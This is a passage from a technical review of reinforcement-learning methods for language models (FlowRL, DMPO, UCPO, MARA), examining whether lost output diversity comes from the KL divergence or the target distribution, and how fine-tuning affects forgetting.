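Leave out the length normalization for now and suppose the answers come from a fixed distribution μ. Then

∇E_μ[δ²] = 2·E_μ[ δ·∇ln π ].

When training is fully on-policy, μ is the current policy. Since ζ is the same for every answer to a question and E_π[∇ln π] = 0, replacing ζ with the true ln Z does not change the average. The error then becomes ln(π/p), and

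2·E_π[ ln(π/p)·∇ln π ] = 2·∇KL(π‖p) = −(2/β)·∇J(π).

The trajectory-balance gradient is therefore twice the reverse-KL gradient, and it points in the same direction as the gradient of KL-penalized RL. The derivation must hold the sampling distribution fixed, as training code does, because differentiating through it would add a term E_π[δ²·∇ln π].

Zhu and colleagues prove this equivalence and explain that they use the reverse KL because they can sample only from the policy. FlowRL thus has the same target and divergence as KL-penalized RL when training is on-policy and without length normalization. The learned normalizer acts as a baseline. The value of ζ that minimizes the squared loss is J(π)/β, the average penalized reward divided by β, and it equals ln Z only once the policy reaches the target.

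A lead over PPO or GRPO therefore can't be explained by a change of divergence. It could come from a change of target if the baselines had no KL penalty, but Zhu and colleagues do not report the baselines' KL coefficient. They say only that PPO and GRPO followed the official recipes of veRL, a training library.

### FlowRL's lead on mathematics and code

The mathematics runs started from Qwen2.5 base models. All methods used the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and GRPO and FlowRL sampled eight answers per question. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 answers per problem, which estimates pass@1. It separates three competition sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) from MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

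| Method | 7B: AIME, AMC | 7B: other three | 7B: all six | 32B: AIME, AMC | 32B: other three | 32B: all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.4 | 33.6 | 23.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 22.7 |
| PPO | 26.7 | 37.3 | 32.0 | 41.2 | 45.3 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 35.7 | 32.5 | 38.2 | 38.5 | 38.3 |
| FlowRL | 26.9 | 44.3 | 35.6 | 39.9 | 56.9 | 48.4 |

FlowRL's overall lead comes entirely from MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. On AIME and AMC, GRPO was ahead at 7 billion parameters and PPO at 32 billion. The form of the answers may explain this split. The training problems come from the DAPO collection and all have whole-number answers, as do AIME and the usual version of AMC, while the other three sets include many fractions and formulas. The PPO and GRPO models may have learned to force every answer into a whole number, and the FlowRL model may have done so less. GRPO's scores at 32 billion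 parameters are consistent with this. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 77% on AMC but only from 52% to 62% on the generally easier MATH-500, and it fell from 27% to 19% on Minerva. If so, FlowRL's lead would have little to do with the variety of its reasoning.

Tuning also favored FlowRL, because Zhu and colleagues tried four values of β on the test benchmarks and reported the best result, but describe no similar search for PPO or GRPO. With β = 1/5, the 7-billion-parameter FlowRL model scored 31.3, below both baselines.

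FlowRL led on all three code benchmarks when training started from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model. Its Codeforces rating was 1,549, against 1,403 for PPO and 1,314 for GRPO. LiveCodeBench is the only benchmark with scores for more than one attempt. FlowRL's average accuracy there was 37.4%, against 35.1% for PPO and 32.8% for GRPO, and its pass@16 was 56.3%, against 54.5% and 52.3%. Its lead was slightly smaller at pass@16, where it solved five more of the 279 problems than PPO. The lead should have grown with the number of attempts if FlowRL mainly preserved variety.

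The evidence for diversity comes from GPT-4o-mini, which read all 16 solutions to each AIME problem and rated the variety of approaches from 1 to 5. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the most varied baseline. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with FlowRL, reports 2.64 for FlowRL, 1.21 for GRPO and 1.15 for PPO with a similar judge. But the ratings cover wrong solutions as well as correct ones, and fewer than a quarter of FlowRL's AIME attempts were correct, so its scores mostly reflect variety among wrong solutions.

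### Target, normalizer and stale samples

Length normalization greatly changes the target. Liu and colleagues show that if every answer has L tokens, dividing by L is equivalent to replacing β with β/L. For answers of 1,000 tokens, β falls from 1/15 to 1/15,000, and the pull toward the base model nearly vanishes. If such an answer had become e^100 times as likely as under the base model, this drift would add only 0.1 to the error, while a reward one standard deviation above the group's mean contributes 15. The remaining gradient is close to that of GRPO without a KL penalty, since GRPO in its original form also weights each answer by its normalized reward and divides by its length. The tilted target can therefore hardly explain a lead over an unpenalized baseline. If the baselines did have a penalty, FlowRL's advantage might even come from its weaker penalty.

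The learned normalizer is not a convincing explanation either. Liu and colleagues replaced ζ at every step with a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. At 7 billion parameters, average accuracy was 36.2, slightly above the 35.6 of ordinary FlowRL. This is not very surprising, because such a number is small next to reward terms of around 15. At 32 billion parameters, the random version scored 44.7 against 48.4, so the learned normalizer may help there, but the random version still beat PPO and GRPO. Another variant, labeled ConstantLogZ, reached only 25.3 at 7 billion parameters. In on-policy training, the normalizer does not affect the average trajectory-balance gradient. The 11-point gap between two uninformative normalizers therefore suggests that these scores depend heavily on noise or implementation details.

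FlowRL also uses importance weights to correct for stale samples. Without them, its average at 7 billion parameters fell from 35.6 to 26.7, well below GRPO. When clipping, PPO and GRPO remove a sample's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction, whereas FlowRL only limits the weight and keeps learning from the sample. This difference is a plausible source of FlowRL's lead, but the evidence is thin. With the usual clipping range, the weight stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so it is hard to see why removing it would lower the average by nine points. Running GRPO with FlowRL's weights would test the idea directly, but neither paper reports doing so.

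Step size is another possible explanation. In FlowRL's public training log, the gradient norm never fell below 158 and exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, while GRPO's averaged 0.24. Liu and colleagues list a gradient-clipping limit of 1.0 for all three methods. That limit would scale every FlowRL gradient down to a norm of 1.0 and leave most GRPO gradients unchanged.

GFlowRL drops the extra network and sets ζ to the group's average of r/β − ln(π_old/a). This average is a sample estimate of J(π)/β, so the method returns to an ordinary baseline. GFlowRL also clips large errors, which raised accuracy at 7 billion parameters from 37.0 to 40.9. The PPO, GRPO and FlowRL scores reported alongside that result are almost all identical to those in the FlowRL paper, so they appear to come from the older runs. Those runs sampled 8 answers per question, while GFlowRL's settings list 16.

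Liu and colleagues also trained two larger Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The listed settings have no KL penalty. GFlowRL scored 78.3 against GRPO's 75.8 on the 30-billion-parameter model, and 83.4 against 82.4 on the 235-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, GFlowRL trained for 30 steps and GRPO for 100. FlowRL failed to converge on either model. GFlowRL's leads over GRPO are much smaller here than its 8.4-point lead at 7 billion parameters, but the Qwen3 models started from far higher scores and had less room to improve.

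### DMPO and an outside test of FlowRL

Few unrelated groups have replicated FlowRL. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, used it as a baseline for their own method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO). The two papers share no authors, though both have contributors at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, FlowRL averaged 40.2 on the same six benchmarks, below GRPO's 42.5. On MATH-500, FlowRL scored 82.4 and GRPO 83.8, whereas Zhu and colleagues had FlowRL ten points ahead at this size. Li and colleagues' training problems were not limited to whole-number answers, so the reversal fits the explanation based on answer format. The result is only weak evidence against FlowRL, because the base model also differed and Li and colleagues had little incentive to tune a rival method.

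DMPO aims for the mass-covering forward KL. For each question, the method samples a group of G = 8 answers and gives answer i a target share of the group,

p_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β),

again with β = 1/15. It then computes each answer's average log-probability per token, φ_i, and turns these averages into the policy's shares,

q_i = exp(φ_i) / Σ_j exp(φ_j).

The matching loss is the mean of (p_i − q_i)² over the group. Li and colleagues chose squared error over the forward KL because the KL's gradient contains p_i/q_i, which can become very large. The full DMPO loss is the GRPO loss plus the matching loss weighted by λ = 2.

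This is a loose approximation to the forward KL. The target shares do not involve the base model, and nothing corrects for how often the policy samples each solution. If three of four correct answers in a group use the same method, that method gets three-quarters of the target. DPG would divide by the policy's probability of each solution to correct for this repetition.

The policy's shares also can't come close to the target. Average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.4 give shares that differ by only about 10%. To cut a wrong answer's share to 1% of a correct one's, the policy would have to lower its log-probability by 4.6 nats per token. In practice q_i stays near 1/G. With a yes-or-no reward and c correct answers in the group, p_i is about 1/c for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the difference p_i − q_i is roughly

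(1/c)·(r_i − mean reward).

Within a question, the matching term therefore pushes in nearly the same direction as GRPO. It differs mainly between questions, giving more weight to groups with few correct answers. A rescaled reward could do the same, as with low values of α in Lean.

DMPO averaged 44.5 on mathematics, two points above GRPO, and led on all six benchmarks by 0.9 to 3.5 points. The comparison was reasonably fair, since all methods trained without a KL penalty and used the same data, group size, learning rate and 250 updates, though a DMPO step took about 15% longer than a GRPO step. But Li and colleagues chose λ and β using one of the benchmarks they report, and they give no results from repeated runs. On Minerva, which was scored on one answer per problem, the 1.5-point lead amounts to four problems out of 272.

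The mathematics scores all measure single attempts. Results for multiple attempts exist only for hard optimization problems posed as images, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. These are scored by a quality ratio, which compares a valid solution with a conventional solver's and is zero for an invalid one. DMPO scored 43.1%, FlowRL 38.9% and GRPO 38.4%. With 16 attempts per problem, DMPO reached 58.3% and GRPO 51.9%, although both found a valid solution almost every time (97.9% and 96.0%). This supports the claim that DMPO keeps finding better solutions as attempts increase.

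It is less clear that distribution matching caused the improvement. The matching loss alone scored 38.5%, the same as GRPO, and only the combination of the two scored higher. DMPO's policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's during training. Li and colleagues interpret this as varied strategies with less random wording, but they did not count distinct strategies.

### Equal probability for every correct answer

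*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO; Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) makes the target itself more diverse by assigning every correct answer the same probability. For the earlier question with correct answers B, C and D, this target assigns one-third to each, while the filtered target assigns them 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025.

The motivation is that the objective of plain RL with a yes-or-no reward doesn't specify how to divide probability among correct answers. Lochab and colleagues show the consequence in a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. Even when the three started with equal probability, GRPO concentrated on one of them in all five runs, and which one varied from run to run. By chance, one correct output appears more often in an early batch and gets a larger total update, so it appears more often in later batches too. UCPO kept the three nearly equally likely.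 A general entropy bonus also preserved variety, but it moved probability to wrong outputs.

With s again the success rate, π₊ the policy restricted to correct answers, and u the uniform distribution over those answers, UCPO maximizes

ln s − τ·KL(u‖π₊).

At τ = 0 the objective depends only on the success rate. At τ = 1 it equals −KL(u‖π), so UCPO becomes forward-KL matching to a uniform target. This follows from the same identity that explained DPG's plateau on GPT-2. The experiments used τ = 0.2.

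Within a sampled group, UCPO gives correct answers the same total weight as GRPO does but shifts some of it toward the less likely ones. If a group has two correct answers and one is four times as likely as the other, GRPO weights them equally, while UCPO gives 44% of the weight to the more likely answer and 56% to the less likely one.

The uniform target gives a clear solution the same probability as any other token string that a checker would accept, and the vast majority of those strings are nonsense followed by the right final answer. Lochab and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis of collapse by treating each output as a group of solutions that share a strategy, but the algorithm works on individual texts. A small τ and a starting model that rarely writes nonsense presumably keep training away from the uniform optimum.

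The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column has the highest pass@64 among five other methods meant to preserve diversity.

| Starting model | GRPO: pass@1 | UCPO: pass@1 | GRPO: pass@64 | UCPO: pass@64 | Best other: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
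| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 72.4 |

The gain over GRPO appears only in pass@k at large k. It recurs on all three models, while pass@1 drops by two points on the smallest and by almost nothing on the others. GRPO had no KL penalty, and the two methods took the same time per step. The lead over the next-best method is less than one point each time. Two AIME exams of 30 problems each also make up two-fifths of the average, so UCPO's ten-point gain over GRPO on AIME 2024 with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model amounts to three problems.

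Lochab and colleagues tested five values of τ on the smallest model and used the one with the best pass@64 on the reported benchmarks. At τ = 0.5, average pass@64 was lower than GRPO's. They ran a similar search for the entropy bonus, so at least one baseline was tuned comparably.

They also measured diversity among correct solutions only, which is a better test than FlowRL's ratings. For each correct solution, they computed the share of its formulas that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. The average was 0.215 for UCPO and 0.182 for GRPO. The gap was largest on AIME, where UCPO scored 0.218 and GRPO 0.150. The measure has its own bias, because a formula is more likely to be unique when a model solves the problem fewer times.

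GRPO's coverage on Qwen2.5-7B fell below the untrained model's at large k, as it had on Lean. The main results omit the untrained models, so they don't show whether UCPO recovers all of that lost coverage.

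## Is the divergence or the target to blame for lost diversity?

Many researchers blame lost diversity on the reverse KL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard account, in which a model trained to minimize the forward KL covers the whole target, while one trained to minimize the reverse KL can settle on a single high-reward region. Li and colleagues built DMPO on this premise, arguing that the usual RL methods are prone to mode collapse because they all minimize the reverse KL.

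The usual illustration is a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. If the peaks are at −3 and 3 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the best fit under forward KL is centered at 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. It covers both peaks but is highest in the gap between them. The best fit under reverse KL sits almost exactly on one peak and puts almost no probability on the other.

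GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this contrast arises because a single bell curve is too simple to match the target. When they used a distribution that could give each outcome any probability, minimizing either KL recovered both peaks. They count large language models among the flexible distributions, so they look for the cause of collapse in the target.

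### Odds in the tilted target

For any two texts x and y, the normalizer cancels from the odds in the tilted target:

p(x)/p(y) = (a(x)/a(y))·exp( (r(x) − r(y))/β ).

Suppose two answers have base probabilities of 0.2 and 0.002, and both earn a reward of 1. Because the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds between the answers stay at 100 to 1 for every β. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers rarer without changing those odds. If no other answer is correct, a policy that matched the target perfectly would still give the second answer at most about 1% of the time.

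Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base model, but one scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.01, the target distribution makes the higher-scoring answer e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the factor is e^100, or about 10^43. Such gaps are common with a reward model, which rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score. A model that matches this target perfectly is not diverse, whichever divergence the training minimizes.

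The two effects can also offset each other. If the answer with base probability 0.002 scores 0.1 higher, the two answers are equally likely at β = 0.1/ln 100, or about 0.022. At β = 0.03 the common answer is 3.6 times as likely as the rare one, and at β = 0.01 the rare one is 220 times as likely. Only a narrow range of β gives both answers a substantial probability.

How strong this argument is depends on what counts as lost diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard the 100-to-1 target has collapsed, although its correct answers are exactly as varied as the base model's. With a yes-or-no reward, the tilted target makes every correct answer more likely than it was under the base model, so a policy that matched it would have at least the base model's coverage at any number of attempts. The equal-reward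 argument can therefore explain why RL doesn't bring out rare solutions, but not the loss of theorems under plain RL on Lean. With graded rewards and a small β, however, the target itself can be less varied than the base model.

### Forward KL as a penalty

One proposed remedy replaces the usual penalty, KL(π‖a), with KL(a‖π). This sounds like a switch to forward-KL matching, but it changes the target as well. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the new optimum is

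p(x) = β·a(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. They also prove that the gradient of this objective is generally not a forward-KL gradient toward any fixed target. Forward-KL matching, on the other hand, has the tilted target itself as its optimum.

In the four-answer question with β = 0.2, the forward penalty would give the wrong answer a probability of 0.11, compared with 0.010 in the tilted target. The three correct answers would keep their base-model proportions, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.20 and 0.02. When rewards are graded, the forward penalty favors better answers much less strongly than the tilted target does. For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β = 0.01, its optimum favors the better one by 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. So the forward penalty can preserve more variety at a given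 β, but it doesn't equalize the probabilities of answers that earn the same reward.

Experiments that compare the two penalties therefore change the target along with the divergence. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a model trained with a reverse-KL penalty produced one style of solution, while one trained with a forward-KL penalty produced several. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found the reverse penalty better for mathematics and suggests that the forward penalty keeps entropy too high for such problems. The change in target alone could explain both results. The comparison is even less clear because, as GX-Chen and colleagues note, GRPO may have accidentally estimated the forward KL when its developers meant to use the reverse.

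The first version of the GX-Chen paper held that diversity depends mainly on β, the rewards and the base probabilities rather than on the type of KL. The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), states more carefully that the penalty determines both the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes.

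### Rescaling the reward

If the target is the problem, the remedy is a different target. GX-Chen and colleagues obtain one by changing the rewards, in a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA):

1. Sample a batch of answers from the policy and score them.
2. Set a threshold for a good answer, either a fixed score or an upper percentile of the batch.
3. Among the good answers, choose the one with the highest base probability as the anchor, z.
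4. Replace the reward of each good answer y with r(z) + β·(ln a(z) − ln a(y)), and leave all other rewards alone.
5. Update the policy with the usual penalized objective.

Of the two answers with base probabilities of 0.2 and 0.002, the first is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.01, the second gets a bonus of 0.01·ln 100, or about 0.046. The tilt turns this bonus into a factor of 100, which exactly cancels the difference in base probability. Every good answer ends up with the same unnormalized weight, a(z)·exp(r(z)/β), while the weights of the other answers don't change. With the usual penalty, the procedure is equivalent to replacing each good answer's base probability with the anchor's. This relaxes the penalty for good answers that the base model rarely writes.

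GX-Chen and colleagues describe the change in reward as minimal, which is true for short answers but not always for long ones. A long solution can easily be 200 nats less likely than the anchor, which at β = 0.01 would give it a bonus of 2, twice the reward for being correct. MARA's target also shares UCPO's flaw of giving a clear solution no more probability than nonsensical text that passes the checker.

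### From 100 tokens to molecules

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested their formulas on a policy that chooses one of 100 tokens, with a separate adjustable score for each, so it can represent any distribution. They trained it for 3,000 steps in batches of 32. With a small β the policy collapsed onto the tokens with the highest reward, and with a large β it kept more variety but also more poor tokens. When two groups of tokens earned the same reward but differed 15-fold in base probability, training left that ratio unchanged. In another test, the rarer of two groups had a reward of 1.0 and the more common one had 0.75. Their formula put the switch in the policy's preference at β = 0.132, and the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10. MARA gave all good tokens about equal probability under either penalty.

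In the first language-model test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the runs without MARA collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. The result was similar for forward and reverse KL penalties, which is the main evidence for the claim that either penalty fails when used naively.

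The target doesn't fully explain these collapses. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model prefers, but the others settled on 2, which the target makes less likely than 1. The target also includes both numbers. If the base model wrote 1 three times as often as 2, the target would still give 2 a probability of one quarter. For a policy that wrote 1 in 99% of its answers, the penalized reward would then be only 3.5β higher for 2 than for 1, or 0.035 at β = 0.01, which noise could easily outweigh. MARA would raise that difference only to 4.6β, so its success suggests that the base model's preference was much stronger than three to one. In that case, the target does explain part of the collapse.

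The second test used a reward model instead of a checker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English chat prompts, then sampled ten answers per prompt from a separate set of prompts that invite varied replies. A different reward model scored these answers. RLOO is the closest baseline, since the MARA runs used a modified RLOO-style algorithm.

| Method | Test reward | Distinct answers out of ten | Semantic diversity |
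|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers. The advantage of reverse-penalty MARA, the version that the theory covers, over RLOO in distinct answers is therefore well within the noise. Forward-penalty MARA has a clearer lead, but the penalty alone might account for it, and the table has no forward-penalty run without MARA to test this. There was also little lost diversity to restore, because RLOO had reduced the number of distinct answers only from 4.01 to 3.88.

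The third test concerned models that write molecules as strings of characters. REINVENT, an established RL method for such models, had a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations per run. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, drug-likeness and whether a chemist could synthesize the molecule. Adding MARA raised the number of unique molecules scoring at least 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on a harder one, averaged over five seeds. It did not increase structural variety, as the number of clearly different structural groups fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and was nearly unchanged on the second (35 and 36). The gains also depend on σ, the weight of the reward relative to the original model. These figures are for σ = 128, but at σ = 256, REINVENT without MARA found more high-scoring molecules in three of the four combinations of task and threshold.

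### When the policy cannot match the target

The argument from the target depends on the policy reaching it. When the policy can't, the result can change a lot. Suppose, for example, that the base model uses two methods equally often on a problem, and that one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. The policy can choose a method but can't tell in advance which attempts will contain a mistake. At β = 0.01, the tilted target consists almost entirely of correct solutions, split 9 to 8 between the methods.

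Under forward KL, the best available policy copies this split, using the methods 53% and 47% of the time, and succeeds in 85% of attempts. Under reverse KL, the best policy uses each method in proportion to exp(success rate/β). The ten-point gap in success rates then becomes odds of 22,000 to 1 in favor of the first method, so the policy almost never uses the second and succeeds in 90% of attempts. Both policies have the same diverse target, so the loss of the second method here is due to the divergence alone.

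Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a more general result for strategies with fixed average rewards. If the gap in average reward between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to β, the optimum concentrates on one strategy under either a KL or a Jensen-Shannon penalty. Treating each strategy's reward as fixed imposes the same limit on capacity, because it rules out a policy that learns to avoid the slips.

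In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) argues against reverse KL using a toy model small enough to compute exactly, so the results have no sampling noise. Dymetman helped develop DPG and co-wrote the α-DPG paper, which also blames reverse KL. Each text in the toy model has three tokens, each token has three possible values, and a text is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible texts are correct, and the base model writes a correct one 35% of the time. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the filtered target.

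As β shrank, KL-penalized training put 97% of the probability on three texts (at β = 0.2), then 97% on just one (at β = 0.1). Entropy eventually fell to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered target. The policy with the lowest forward KL to that target stayed far closer to it, at 1.0 nats instead of 6.3, but only 39% of its texts were correct, barely more than the base model's. Forward KL thus preserved variety but lost nearly all the improvement in accuracy, and few users would want that policy if they could sample only once.

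Even here, limited capacity explains only part of the collapse. A policy of this kind can produce three different texts, one for each middle token, and still always be correct. It scores higher on the penalized objective than a policy that produces a single text, because it stays closer to the base model. The final drop from three texts to one must therefore come from the path of training.

### Different paths to a shared optimum

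Dymetman reports direct evidence of such a path effect. Exact gradient training at small β collapsed even when the policy could represent the filtered target, because the strong early push toward correct texts moved the policy toward a single text before it came near the target. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β largely prevented this. In the f-DPG experiments, a reverse-KL policy with a reachable target also lost entropy early, though it later recovered. Training runs with the same optimum can therefore differ in diversity when training stops.

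Part of the path effect comes from the way policy gradients work. If each answer has its own adjustable score, one step of plain RL changes the log odds between two correct answers x and y in proportion to

(π(x) − π(y))·(1 − s),

where s is the success rate. The more likely answer pulls further ahead for as long as the policy still makes mistakes. Lochab and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO and add that recovery becomes unlikely once an answer's probability is far below one over the number of samples per prompt, because training then almost never sees it.

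*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from this feedback that collapse is inevitable under expected-return training, even with perfect exploration and no noise, and that KL penalties only soften it. That conclusion is too strong for a run that converges, because with any β above zero the objective has a single optimum, which preserves the base model's proportions among equally rewarded answers. But it fairly describes many real runs, where β is tiny or zero. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, much as DPG divides by the policy's probability of a text.

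Sampling noise is a separate cause of lost diversity. In Lochab and colleagues' toy model, GRPO settled on a different correct output from run to run. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) derives the same effect mathematically, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares it to genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a small population by chance. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of answers per prompt, so quadrupling that number halves them. Such noise would explain why some runs in the number-picking task settled on 2.

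### An experiment that would separate the causes

The first step would be to measure the target's diversity. This is easy with a yes-or-no reward and a small β, because the base model's correct samples can stand in for samples from the target. If the target is less diverse than the base model, that loss is due to the target. Any further loss in the trained policy is due to the divergence, limited capacity or the path of training. The next step would be to train the same model toward two targets, one tilted and one flattened as in MARA, using both forward and reverse KL for each. Several seeds, repeated measurements and runs long enough to converge would distinguish a lasting effect of the divergence from a temporary one. Forward KL would also need samples good enough that gradient noise doesn't determine the result.

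No published experiment appears to have done all of this with a language model trained toward a reward. Go and colleagues changed the divergence but kept the target fixed. GX-Chen and colleagues changed the target, but their language-model runs did not include forward-KL matching.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, come closest to isolating the effect of the divergence. They distilled Qwen3 teachers of three sizes into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems, testing each direction of the KL with training texts from the teacher and from the student. For every teacher and both sources of text, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Switching the source changed entropy only a third to a half as much as switching the direction of the KL, and texts from the student gave slightly higher entropy, so on-policy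 sampling did not cause the drop in entropy. Zucchet and Linderman also prove that the two KLs have nearly the same gradient when student and teacher are already close.

These results show that the divergence can change entropy when the target is fixed, but each curve comes from a single seed, and entropy doesn't measure how many different correct solutions a model produces. Zucchet and Linderman prove that, at a forward-KL optimum, the student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by the remaining KL between them. The extra entropy under forward KL therefore measures how badly the student fits the teacher, and much of it may come from probability the student puts on tokens the teacher would rarely choose.

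## Forgetting: what was measured in 2022 and in 2025

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Studies of fine-tuning use the term for three different things. The first is drift from the base model, measured by a KL divergence. The second is worse text on the trained task, measured by overlap with human-written references or by a count of repeated phrases. The third is lost ability on other tasks, which shows up only in tests unrelated to the training, such as general-knowledge questions for a model trained on arithmetic.

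A model can do badly on one of these measures and well on another. For example, a policy that always writes the same correct proof has drifted far from the base model, but it may answer history questions as well as before. Low drift on the trained task also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. When the task has prompts, the KL penalty and the target distribution apply only to the prompts used in training, so the response to any other prompt depends on how the change in weights happens to carry over.

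The DPG experiments on GPT-2 measured drift and text quality. The repetitive nonsense that REINFORCE produced was damage to the trained task rather than a loss of other abilities. However, GPT-2 wrote without a prompt in these experiments, so the trained task covered nearly everything the model did. The distinction matters more for a model with many uses.

### Conditional DPG: translation, summaries and code

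*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022; first appeared in 2021) extended DPG to models that take an input, such as a sentence to translate. The paper defines forgetting as a loss of capabilities beyond the scope of the training objective, but its experiments measured only drift and text quality on the trained tasks.

Each input c has its own filtered target, p(x|c) = a(x|c)·b(x,c)/Z(c), and training minimizes the forward KL averaged over inputs. The gradient is

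−E_c E_π[ ( a(x|c)·b(x,c) / (Z(c)·π(x|c)) )·∇ln π(x|c) ].

Conditional DPG estimates the normalizer Z(c) for each input from 32 or 64 samples. Leaving it out, as DPG on GPT-2 could, would weight each input by the base model's acceptance rate, so training would concentrate on inputs where the base model already complies. A version that used one running average for all inputs did clearly worse on translation and summarization. The gap was smaller on code, where Z(c) varies less.

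The experiments used T5-small to translate text and summarize news, and GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters to write Python functions. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap with human translations and summaries, which training did not use.

| Task | Requirement | Conditional DPG | REINFORCE | RL with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | Number words become digits | Satisfaction rose from 0.006 to 0.7; BLEU barely fell | Added strings of digits; BLEU collapsed | Little change |
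| News summaries | At least four named entities, all from the article | More entities, more of them correct; ROUGE-L rose | Many irrelevant or invented names; ROUGE-L fell | Little change |
| Python functions | Code compiles, or follows the style guide | Compiling functions rose from about 40% to 65%; fewer style errors | Shorter functions | Simple, repetitive functions |

Some loss of BLEU was unavoidable because the human translations mostly spell numbers out. The better ROUGE-L score probably reflects a flaw in T5, whose output contained too few correct entities before fine-tuning. On code, conditional DPG also kept the length and structural complexity of the base model's functions.

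The RL baselines were again REINFORCE without a penalty and "Ziegler", whose clip range of 0.2 shows that it is PPO. Its KL penalty was tested only with the same controller as in the GPT-2 experiments, which had a target of six nats. If 40% of the base model's functions compiled for every signature, full compliance would need only 0.9 nats, so the six-nat target could have pushed the policy toward degenerate code. On the T5 tasks, the policy stayed close to the base model even though the controller should have kept weakening the penalty. This looks more like a failure to learn than a limit of the penalized objective. The results are good evidence that conditional DPG outperforms REINFORCE, but only weak evidence that it outperforms a well-tuned PPO.

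Korbak and colleagues used the same T5 checkpoint for translation and summarization, but they do not report whether the model trained to write digits still summarized as well as before.

### Tests on other abilities

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured lost abilities directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six benchmarks unrelated to the training task, including general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and code. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct solutions from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. For RL, they used GRPO with a binary reward and no KL penalty. A model can always forget less by learning less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each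 method achieved.

RL raised accuracy on the new task and left scores on the other benchmarks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop. On chemistry, supervised models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off as the 3-billion-parameter model.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on chemistry to find out which part of RL mattered. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that ignores wrong answers used the policy's own samples. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which contrasts correct with incorrect answers, used text from other models. The REINFORCE variant behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so the source of the samples mattered, not the use of wrong answers.

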